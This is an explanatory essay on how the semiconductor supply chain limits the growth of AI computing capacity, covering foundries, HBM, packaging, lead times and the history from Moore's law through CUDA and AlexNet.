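# The semiconductor industry and the growth of computing power for AI: how engineers and firms decide to raise capacity

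## How AI chips are made and what limits their number

The semiconductor industry designs and manufactures the chips inside computers, phones, cars and most other electronic goods. Its fastest-growing customers in the 2020s are companies that train and run artificial intelligence. These companies need compute, meaning calculation, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. They get most of it from accelerators, chips whose circuits suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind, while Google designs the TPU and Amazon designs Trainium. According to *AI chip production*, a running estimate by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Nvidia's chips supply more than 60 percent of it.

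A chain of firms makes each accelerator, and some of them have only one or two competitors, or none. These firms expand at very different speeds, and the number of accelerators produced in a given year depends heavily on what they decided to build several years earlier.

### One accelerator, from design to data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers design the circuit with electronic design automation software, most of which comes from three vendors, the largest being Synopsys and Cadence. They send the finished layout to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly all leading accelerators.

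TSMC makes the chips on silicon wafers in a factory called a fab. A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in a modern fab, and the industry usually counts a fab's output in wafers. Japan's Shin-Etsu is the largest of the few companies that supply blank wafers. Inside the fab, machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted material and clean the surface, then repeat the process layer by layer until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. The printing step, called lithography, uses light to transfer the pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. For the finest layers on leading-edge chips, TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each gigawatt of AI data centre requires a certain number of these machines to make its chips, so the supply of EUV machines is itself a limit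 on AI computing capacity. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply many of the other tools.

Each generation of manufacturing process is called a node. Node names, such as 7nm, 5nm, 3nm (TSMC's N3) and 2nm (N2), once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but are now just labels. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, the trend that Moore's law describes, but its wafers cost more. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the document behind its estimates of chip components, gives a middle estimate of $17,500 for a TSMC wafer on 5nm and $20,000 for one on 3nm.

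A finished wafer holds dozens of identical rectangles called dies, which the manufacturer tests and then cuts apart. Some dies fail, perhaps because of a speck of dust or a slight drift in one machine. The share that work is called the yield, and Epoch AI gives 50 to 85 percent as typical at advanced nodes. Accelerator dies tend to be very large, which lowers their yield because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

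The logic die does the arithmetic but holds little data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside it that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all HBM, and SK Hynix is the largest producer. The amount per accelerator has risen from 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 to 288 on its B300, and the cost has risen too. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that HBM went from 52 percent of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on accelerator components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. The logic die accounted for 13 or 14 percent.

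Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one unit. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Packaging failures are expensive because they waste working dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages made with the mature form of CoWoS work, and somewhat fewer of those made with the more complicated form used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

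After final tests, server makers mount the accelerators in racks with networking and cooling equipment. Most of the racks go to hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. In Epoch AI's model, an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished and eight weeks after packaging starts. Even including the months that the wafer spends in the fab beforehand, an order takes well under a year to fill if every step has free capacity, so the long delays come from a lack of capacity.

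### What multiplies and what caps

Epoch AI works backwards from chips to the wafers that must have gone into them. Turned round, and with one logic die per accelerator, the formula is:

accelerators = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Similar formulas give the number of accelerators that packaging capacity and memory supply allow. Each accelerator needs all three inputs, so the smallest of the three results is the number a manufacturer can finish.

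Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that in one month the chain has the following supplies, and that no package fails.

| Input | Monthly supply | Enough for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 10,000 wafers × 50 dies × 80% yield | 400,000 accelerators |
| Packaging | 20,000 packaging wafers × 15 packages | 300,000 accelerators |
| HBM | 1,600,000 stacks, 8 per accelerator | 200,000 accelerators |

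If a memory shortage limits output to 200,000 AI chips, doubling the foundry's logic wafers would only produce unused dies. Doubling the memory supply instead would raise output to 300,000, the most that packaging capacity allows.

The compute added each month is the number of accelerators made multiplied by the performance of each. A redesign that makes each chip twice as fast doubles that compute without a new fab, provided the new chip uses no more silicon or memory than the old one, but often it uses more. Doubling a die's area roughly halves the number that fit on a wafer and also lowers the yield, so a chip's speed can improve much faster than the compute from each wafer.

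Growth rates multiply in the same way. If wafers for AI increase by 50 percent in a year, yield by 10 percent, and performance per chip by 40 percent, while dies per wafer stay the same, then new compute grows 2.3-fold (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.4), even though no single factor doubled. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of AI's near future, split growth more crudely. It predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with a factor of 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. On that forecast, manufacturing volume matters more than better designs. The overall rate looks a little low so far, since Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

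AI accelerators share leading-edge fabs with phone, PC and networking chips, so the number of wafers used for AI can increase because fabs produce more or because AI companies take wafers from other buyers. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 the four big designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. (Epoch's other pages give slightly lower figures for logic and CoWoS.) A designer short of logic wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker, while one short of HBM could do little except outbid another AI company.

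The scarce part has also changed, much as in the invented example. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took 99 percent of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 over the year, and the designers' share dropped to around 85 percent. By that time memory was in short supply. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI describes this shift and expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to 3nm. All these shares are inferred, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity and Nvidia does not report how many of each chip it sells. Epoch AI divides revenues by estimated prices and relies on analysts for the rest. Even large errors would not erase a gap as wide as 12 percent against 90, but they might erase a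 difference of a few points between quarters.

The last term is years in service. Accelerators keep working after the year they ship, so the compute available at any time is the sum of several years' output, minus the chips that owners have retired. Durability matters less when compute is growing this fast. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year and no chips wear out, those from the latest two years still make up 85 percent of it (1 − 1/2.6²). Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives the small share of older chips as one reason for not tracking them. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production* shows the same pattern in past data, with older Nvidia generations tending to fall below half of the company's cumulative compute about four years after their introduction. If growth slowed to 20 percent a year, the latest two years would account for only 31 percent of the stock, and how long chips last would matter a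 great deal.

### How few firms do each step

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) measured concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. HBM scores 4,174, as would a market split among three firms with shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent. The shares below are Akimitsu's, for 2025.

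| Step | Leading share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| Silicon wafers | 90% (five firms) | not available |
| Fab equipment overall | 70% (five firms) | not available |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge logic | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
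| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |

Some of these figures are less certain than others. Many come from commercial market trackers, and the shares they report change from quarter to quarter. The figure for leading-edge logic refers to a country, although most of that production is TSMC's. The 86 percent for accelerators is an analysts' estimate that must refer to Nvidia, and it is well above the 60-odd percent of total compute that Epoch AI attributes to the company. Perhaps the higher figure leaves out chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres. None of this changes the broad picture, in which cloud companies have several rivals but anyone who wants to print the finest patterns on a leading-edge chip has to buy from ASML.

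Akimitsu also distinguishes two harms that concentration can do, a high price and a missing input. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises that cost by about θ percent. Gallium, a metal that China produces almost alone, is such a tiny part of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise would barely change the total, but a manufacturer that can't get any can't make the chips that need it. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the input altogether. That seems right for minerals, but it doesn't apply to memory. HBM accounts for 63 percent of component spending, so a 10 percent rise in its price adds about 6 percent to the cost of the components. The three memory makers can therefore affect AI's compute through price as well as quantity.

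### How long each part takes to expand

Data centres can be built quickly. The investment firm BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the AI company xAI as saying it finished its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, after others had told it to expect 24 months. xAI was advertising its own speed and started with an empty factory building, but the achievement was real. Larger sites take longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that one-gigawatt campuses, which use roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build. The first buildings can open well before the whole campus is finished, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

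Those times assume that electricity is available. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to figures that Akimitsu cites. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts on a January 2026 earnings call that he had raised this with a cloud company (TSMC 2026). The cloud company replied that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. A cloud company that wants more wafers has good reason to tell its supplier this, and Wei had reason to repeat it to investors, so the reply is weak evidence that power was no constraint but better evidence of how far ahead a large buyer has to plan.

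Fabs take longer to bring into production. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts." He was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a chip factory, and the head of the dominant foundry would naturally stress how hard the business is to enter. TSMC's own schedule in Arizona supports at least his estimate of the time needed to reach full output. The building for its second fab there was complete by January 2026, and the machines were due to go in during the year. Even after moving the date forward, TSMC expected high-volume production only in the second half of 2027.

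A new node takes longest because engineers must develop the process before any fab can run it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, the successor to TSMC's 2nm generation, build the capacity and ramp it up. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, so by that estimate the work began between 2021 and 2023, around or before the release of ChatGPT.

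These differences did not matter much while AI developers needed little hardware. With each increase in scale, developers have had to wait for something that takes longer to supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* recounts that they first rented small amounts of compute, then began buying GPUs by the tens of thousands, and now need new data centres and more chip fabrication.

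When demand jumps, supply rises in stages. For the first months, buyers bid against each other for existing capacity. The foundry can produce somewhat more by running its machines harder or converting them, as TSMC has been doing by turning 5nm tools over to 3nm. New data centres are ready to receive chips within a year or two, but a fab begun at the same time reaches full output three to five years after the jump. Until then, some buyers can't get all the chips they want. There was such a shortage in 2026. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported Wei's admission in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply". Of the three additional 3nm fabs that TSMC had described in April, the first was due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the last in 2028.

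Long lead times also mean that a foundry has to forecast demand years ahead when it decides whether to build a fab. Suppose it plans a line for AI chips alone, four years ahead. By then, demand will be 7.4 times today's level if it grows 1.65-fold a year, the rate in AI 2027's forecast, but only 2.9 times if it grows 1.3-fold a year. If the foundry builds for the faster rate and demand grows at the slower one, it will have 2.6 times the capacity it can sell. If it builds for the slower rate and demand grows at the faster one, it will be able to meet less than 40 percent of its orders. A hyperscaler needs to plan its next data centre only eighteen months ahead, so if it overestimates growth by the same amount, it overbuilds by about 43 percent.

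## 1965 to 2005: Moore's law as a shared timetable

Chipmakers had to plan years ahead long before AI companies became their customers. For much of that time, a trend called Moore's law let everyone in the industry predict roughly how good the next generation of chips would be and when it would arrive. It did not help them predict how many chips people would buy, and firms that guessed wrong lost a great deal of money.

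### The cheapest number of components

In April 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. An integrated circuit puts many components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. Customers could still buy the components separately and wire them together, so Fairchild had to show that integration was cheaper. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that at any given time, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip.

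Packaging a chip costs about the same whether it holds ten components or fifty, so adding components lowers the packaging cost of each one. But the yield, the share of chips that work, falls as components are added. In an invented example, each chip costs $10 to make and package. With 10 components and almost no failures, a component costs about $1. With 50 components and a yield of 80 percent it costs 25 cents, and with 100 components and a yield of 30 percent it costs 33 cents. Fifty components per chip is the cheapest of the three options, and Moore gave the same figure for 1965. As engineers eliminate defects, the cheapest number of components per chip rises and the cost per component falls.

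Moore expected the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. Moore (1995) later explained that the first point was a single transistor, or two to the power of zero. Doubling every year from there gives 64 components in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to better yields and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed." He was predicting which chips would be economical to make, since anyone willing to pay more per component could already build a more complicated chip.

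Complexity did roughly double every year until 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, traced the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three sources. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines and spaces had made them 32 times denser. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design of devices and circuits, mostly the use of silicon that earlier chips had wasted on isolation and wiring. He thought that chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but that cleverer design could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, a doubling about every 21 months. Moore suggested that growth in complexity would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

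Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but it began sooner than he expected. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, a history based partly on interviews with Moore, explains that he was counting on a very dense new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device. It failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once.

### Why a smaller transistor was also faster

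Moore's cost argument would have been much weaker if packing more transistors onto a chip had made it overheat. The rules for avoiding that came from IBM. In 1970 its research managers wanted semiconductor memory cheap enough to replace fast magnetic drums and disks. Their target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousandth of the cost of main memory. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recalls that his department needed transistors a fifth of the existing size. He and Robert Dennard decided to shrink a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one.

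This transistor was the MOSFET, the type in nearly all modern chips. A voltage on its gate, which a thin insulator separates from the silicon, turns a current on or off. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) divided every dimension by a factor κ, including the insulator's thickness. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied by κ the concentration of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. An electric field is voltage divided by distance, so the fields inside the smaller transistor stay the same and it behaves much as before.

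Current falls by a factor of κ. Capacitance, the charge a part stores per volt, also falls by κ, because the part's area shrinks by κ² while its insulator gets thinner by κ. A circuit's switching time is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².

| Quantity | Scaling | Shrink by 5 | Shrink by 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
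| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Voltage and current | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Switching time | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Circuits in the same area | κ² | 25 | 2 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shrinking a chip's circuits by a factor of five thus fits 25 times as many in the same area, and each switches five times as fast. The chip can do 125 times as many switching operations a second without using more power or getting hotter. The last column shows one of Moore's doublings, which gives 2.8 times the operations a second for the same power.

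Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. Once they rescaled the measurements by a factor of five, the two sets of curves nearly matched. Dennard later recalled, in a passage Critchlow quotes, that people at a 1972 conference laughed when he said he needed a 20-nanometre insulator. In the 1974 paper, he and his colleagues also described two things that would not scale. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals on long wires don't speed up. Transistors of any size also need the same change in gate voltage to switch off the last trickle of current, so they leak at low voltages. This leakage was a major reason Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s.

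For years, though, the industry followed only part of the recipe. Critchlow describes how chipmakers kept shrinking dimensions for at least 15 years while leaving the supply at 5 volts, because their customers' other parts ran on 5 volts and marketing staff resisted a change. In the idealised theory, shrinking dimensions by a factor of κ at constant voltage multiplies the heat per unit area by κ³, so a fivefold shrink multiplies it by 125. In real circuits the heat rose less than that, and a lower-power circuit style called CMOS let firms stay at 5 volts for several more years. The physics was understood, but firms still had to agree on when to change, and they moved to 3.3 volts and then lower only from the late 1980s, when makers of workstations and portable computers could no longer tolerate the heat and the drain on batteries.

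### How the trend became a plan

It is unclear when firms began to plan around Moore's law. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". But Lécuyer (2020) writes in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore deliberately used the law to direct research, sell chips and beat competitors, first at Fairchild and then at Intel. According to the trade publication EEJournal, Intel started out in memory because Moore expected memory to gain most from the trend. Moore's and Lécuyer's accounts could both be right if Intel planned around the law while most of its rivals ignored it. Lécuyer adds that Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry because Intel needed other companies to develop materials and machines for each new generation of chips.

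Those suppliers had to be ready at the same time, because a new generation of chips needs a lithography machine, a light-sensitive coating, masks, etching tools and measuring instruments that all work at the same dimensions. A supplier that is two years early has nobody to sell to, and one that is two years late delays everyone else.

American firms started to solve this problem together when they were losing to Japan. In 1987 they set up SEMATECH, a research consortium with a planned budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. The National Academies record that it admitted only US companies and turned away Japan's NEC in 1988. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the workshops that produced SEMATECH's first roadmaps. Both men worked for SEMATECH and had reason to present the exercise as a success, but their account shows that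 the planners got a date right without foreseeing the method. The lithography group wanted quick decisions so that features of 0.35 micrometres would be ready by 1993, and it listed X-rays among the options. SEMATECH demonstrated tools at that size on schedule, but the industry decided only in 1994 to extend its existing optical method that far.

A broader roadmap followed in 1992. Moore chaired the effort for the Semiconductor Industry Association, and about 200 people met for three days in Texas to set out five more generations, up to 2007.

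| | 1992 | 1998 | 2004 | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature size (micrometres) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits per memory chip | 16 million | 256 million | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Memory chip area (mm²) | 132 | 320 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wafer processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.80 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The roadmap also divided the processing cost among the steps, with 35 percent for lithography and 25 percent for metal layers and etching. A lithography company could work out twelve years in advance that its customers would need to print features of 0.12 micrometres for about $1.26 per square centimetre in 2004.

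These figures also help explain why people quote different doubling times for Moore's law. Bits per chip were to quadruple every three years, or double every 18 months. But the chips were also to get larger, so bits per square millimetre would double only about every 25 months. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months.

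For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel say that many experts disputed this, but nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the old one. Organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the first international roadmap came out in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*.

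Leading firms moved faster than planned. Intel was selling processors made on a 90-nanometre (0.09-micrometre) process in early 2004, about three years before the 1992 roadmap's date for 0.10 micrometres. When a target date is public, firms know what their rivals are aiming for, and the safe response is to aim a little earlier.

Firms had learned from the market for DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, that being late could lose them the market. Chips from different makers were interchangeable and sold mainly on price, and the first firm to reach high volume was the first to lower its costs. Mollick describes how American companies lost the 64-kilobit generation around 1980. They fell behind because they ran into problems introducing techniques they would need for the following generation. Japanese firms, which had just been through a government-backed research programme, improved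 their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world DRAM market. Mollick argues that before foreign competition, such a delay would simply have postponed the whole generation.

### Prophecy, physics and demand

Historians and sociologists often describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In this account, each firm spends enough to keep up because it expects its rivals to do the same, and this spending produces the trend they expected. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, complained in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that scholars had studied the trend's effects but treated its causes as natural.

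Mollick accepts much of this and adds that progress was less smooth than the record suggests. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find chips from those years that came close to the limit. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in popular articles in 1977 without that explanation. Some of the law's accuracy also came from changing what it measured, from the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least to the density of memory chips and later the speed of processors.

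The usual objection to explaining Moore's law by shared expectations is that expectations can't make a transistor work. The blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rules, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. Similarly, if aircraft makers had published a roadmap for doubling the speed of airliners every two years, it would have failed within a decade. Demand also mattered. Mollick calls the historical appetite for memory almost bottomless, and without those sales no firm could have paid for the next generation of chips.

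In practice the two readings answer different questions.

Physics and demand explain why a long run of doublings was possible, while shared expectations bear on its pace. Spencer and Seidel describe a 1991 workshop at which industry and government experts drew up a plan to reach 0.12 micrometres by 2000, about a generation early. Chipmakers generally thought they could speed up the technology but doubted it would pay, and the 1992 roadmap put 0.12 micrometres in 2004. Intel was selling chips at 0.13 micrometres in 2001. So physics seems to have left a range of several years, within which competition and expectations determined the date. Firms could not choose freely within that range, since the American memory makers who tried to advance too far around 1980 lost their market, just as laggards would have.

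### What each doubling cost

Keeping to the timetable became more expensive. A rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock holds that the cost of a leading fab doubles about every four years. By the mid-1990s a new one cost more than $1 billion. If components per square centimetre double every two years, they quadruple in the time the fab's cost doubles, so the fab's cost per component still halves. But the owner has to raise twice as much money and sell enough chips to earn it back. Fewer firms could do that with each new generation of fabs.

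Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in 1987 with backing from Taiwan's government and the Dutch electronics company Philips. Most chip companies at the time manufactured their own designs, and those without a fab had to rent spare capacity from firms that might compete with them. TSMC manufactured only other companies' designs, and it could fill one fab with orders from many customers. That made it possible to start a chip company without a fab, as Nvidia's founders did in 1993. It also divided the risk, since a designer had to judge only the demand for its own product, while the foundry took the risk of deciding how much capacity to build for the long term.

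Research costs rose too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping chip density doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They added up research spending from 1971 to 2014 at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. They took transistor counts to have grown at a steady 35 percent a year, no faster as research increased. In the working-paper version, their estimates of the industry-wide increase in researchers range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each firm's research they count as relevant to Moore's law.

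Whether this means that ideas got "harder to find" is debatable. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, objects that the later doublings were far larger in absolute terms. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density is a much bigger step than going from one to two, so it is not surprising that it took more people. The label may deserve that criticism, but a chip company has to pay for the extra researchers either way. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7 percent a year. Spencer and Seidel put the industry's sales growth at over 15 percent a year for several decades, before adjusting for inflation or wages, so firms could afford the growing effort as long as their markets kept expanding.

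### The memory boom of 1993 to 1995

The chip market grew unevenly. Spencer and Seidel wrote their paper in 1995, near the top of a boom, although it was published only in 2004. World chip sales had grown by more than 25 percent in both 1993 and 1994, and Spencer and Seidel expected them to do so again in 1995, to more than $135 billion. Actual sales were about $144 billion. Buyers of personal computers wanted more memory, partly to run Windows 95, and DRAM makers could sell everything they produced at high prices. Firms in Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the United States responded by building fabs.

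Each of those decisions made sense for the individual firm. A company that didn't build would miss the next generation of memory, as American firms had around 1980. But the new fabs started production at about the same time, and computer makers, who had been stockpiling chips, cut their orders. The price of a 16-megabit chip fell from about $50 at the start of 1996 to around $10 by the end of the year. DRAM revenue dropped from roughly $41 billion in 1995 to $25 billion in 1996, and to about $14 billion by 1998.

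Owners kept their new fabs running when prices were low, because most of the cost of a fab is already spent when it opens. Suppose a fab cost $1.5 billion, which its owner spreads over five years at $300 million a year, and materials, wages and power cost another $150 million a year. If prices fall until the fab brings in only $200 million a year, the owner loses $250 million a year by running it and $300 million by shutting it. Every owner in that position keeps producing, so the glut lasts until demand catches up or an owner runs out of money.

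Several firms gave up making memory on their own. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. The next year, Hyundai's chip company took over LG's, forming the business that is now SK Hynix, and NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM operations. The survivors had learned that finishing a fab on schedule could ruin a firm if its competitors did the same. This bust and later ones, including the chip cycle of 2020 to 2023, are part of the reason AI companies have so few memory makers to buy from today.

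### Moravec and Kurzweil borrow the trend

Outside the industry, a few writers used the same trend to predict when machines would match human intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in *Mind Children* (1988) and revised his figures ten years later in an article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He started with the retina because he could compare its work with that of computer vision programs. He estimated that a program would need about 1 billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The whole brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 100 trillion instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s, and robots with humanlike abilities to follow.

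The date depends on the doubling time. Going from 1,000 million instructions a second to Moravec's figure takes about 17 doublings. Counting from 1998, computers would get there in 2023 if speed for a given price doubles every 18 months, and in 2031 if it doubles every two years. An error of a factor of ten in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only five to seven years, so forecasters did not need a precise one. The weaker assumption was that suitable software would appear soon after the hardware.

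Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, went further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs 10 million billion calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing as convincingly as a person, which is a different standard from doing most intellectual work as well as people do. He traced the price of calculation back through vacuum tubes and relays to mechanical machines, and argued that some new technology would take over when chips stopped shrinking. The industry's own planners forecast only 15 years ahead, and not all of them believed even that forecast.

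Little in the engineers' papers from these decades suggests that they saw themselves as working towards human-level AI. In 1965 Moore wrote about home computers, controls for cars and portable telephones. Dennard's group wanted cheaper memory, and the roadmap committees wanted American firms to stay competitive. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, whom Moore credited with coining the term "Moore's law", was a partial exception. In the 1980s he began designing chips that imitated parts of the nervous system, including the retina. Moore was sceptical of predictions like Kurzweil's, and told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that he didn't expect machines to surpass people, at least for a long time.

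## 2006 to 2022: Graphics processors and chips designed for neural networks

Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, just after the usual way of making computers faster had stopped working. For three decades chipmakers had shrunk transistors, lowered the voltage and raised the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. By about 2004, current leaking through the transistors kept them from lowering the voltage much further.

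### Why clock speeds stalled

Under Dennard's rules, a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area could also run 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter. But if the voltage stays the same, the energy each transistor uses to switch falls only by a factor of 1.4, so twice as many transistors give off about 1.4 times as much heat even at the old clock speed, and a faster clock adds more. In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, a processor designed for much higher clock speeds, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since.

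Transistors were still getting smaller, so chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. More cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a task that must run in sequence limits the gain. If an eighth of the work is sequential, 100 cores make the program 7.5 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 8 times as fast. If only a thousandth is sequential, 100 cores make it 91 times as fast.

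Most office software cannot make much use of many cores at once. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) plotted the best scores on a standard processor benchmark over 40 years. Performance grew by 52 percent a year in the best period. After Dennard scaling ended, growth slowed to 23 percent a year, then 12 percent, and finally about 3 percent, a rate at which performance doubles roughly every 20 years. Programs that could use many cores at once did much better. Nickolls, an Nvidia engineer, noted in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (2008), a tutorial for engineers, that individual cores were no longer getting faster while the number of processors on a chip doubled every 18 to 24 months.

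### Graphics cards for general calculation

A program drawing a picture can work out the colour of one pixel without waiting for the others, so makers of graphics processors had long filled their chips with many simple cores, and video game players paid for the development. Scientists noticed that the same chips could do other arithmetic, but they had to write their calculations as if they were drawing something. Nickolls, Buck and colleagues, who mostly worked at Nvidia, wrote in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (2008) that the difficulties of this "are legend".

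In November 2006, Nvidia announced a way around them, a system called CUDA that it said could solve complex problems up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches (NVIDIA, 2006). The first cards that could run CUDA cost $599 and $449, and Nvidia expected to sell them initially to "hardcore gamers", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006).

With CUDA, a programmer writes a short C function that does the work for one element, such as one entry in a long list of numbers. The GPU then runs thousands of copies, called threads. The programmer groups threads into blocks of up to 512, and the threads in a block can share a small, fast memory. Blocks must be independent, so the GPU can run them in any order and on any number of cores. A program written for a laptop's GPU therefore runs faster on a bigger chip without any changes. The main limitation is that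 the hardware handles threads in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction. If some of the 32 need to do something different, the GPU runs the alternatives one after the other.

Neural networks avoid that problem almost completely. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results, so a layer of neurons multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. Each output is a separate sum, calculated with the same steps as the others.

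In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now known as AlexNet in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. AlexNet's five guesses missed the right label about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. The researchers had trained it on 1.2 million images in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and how long the researchers were willing to train it.

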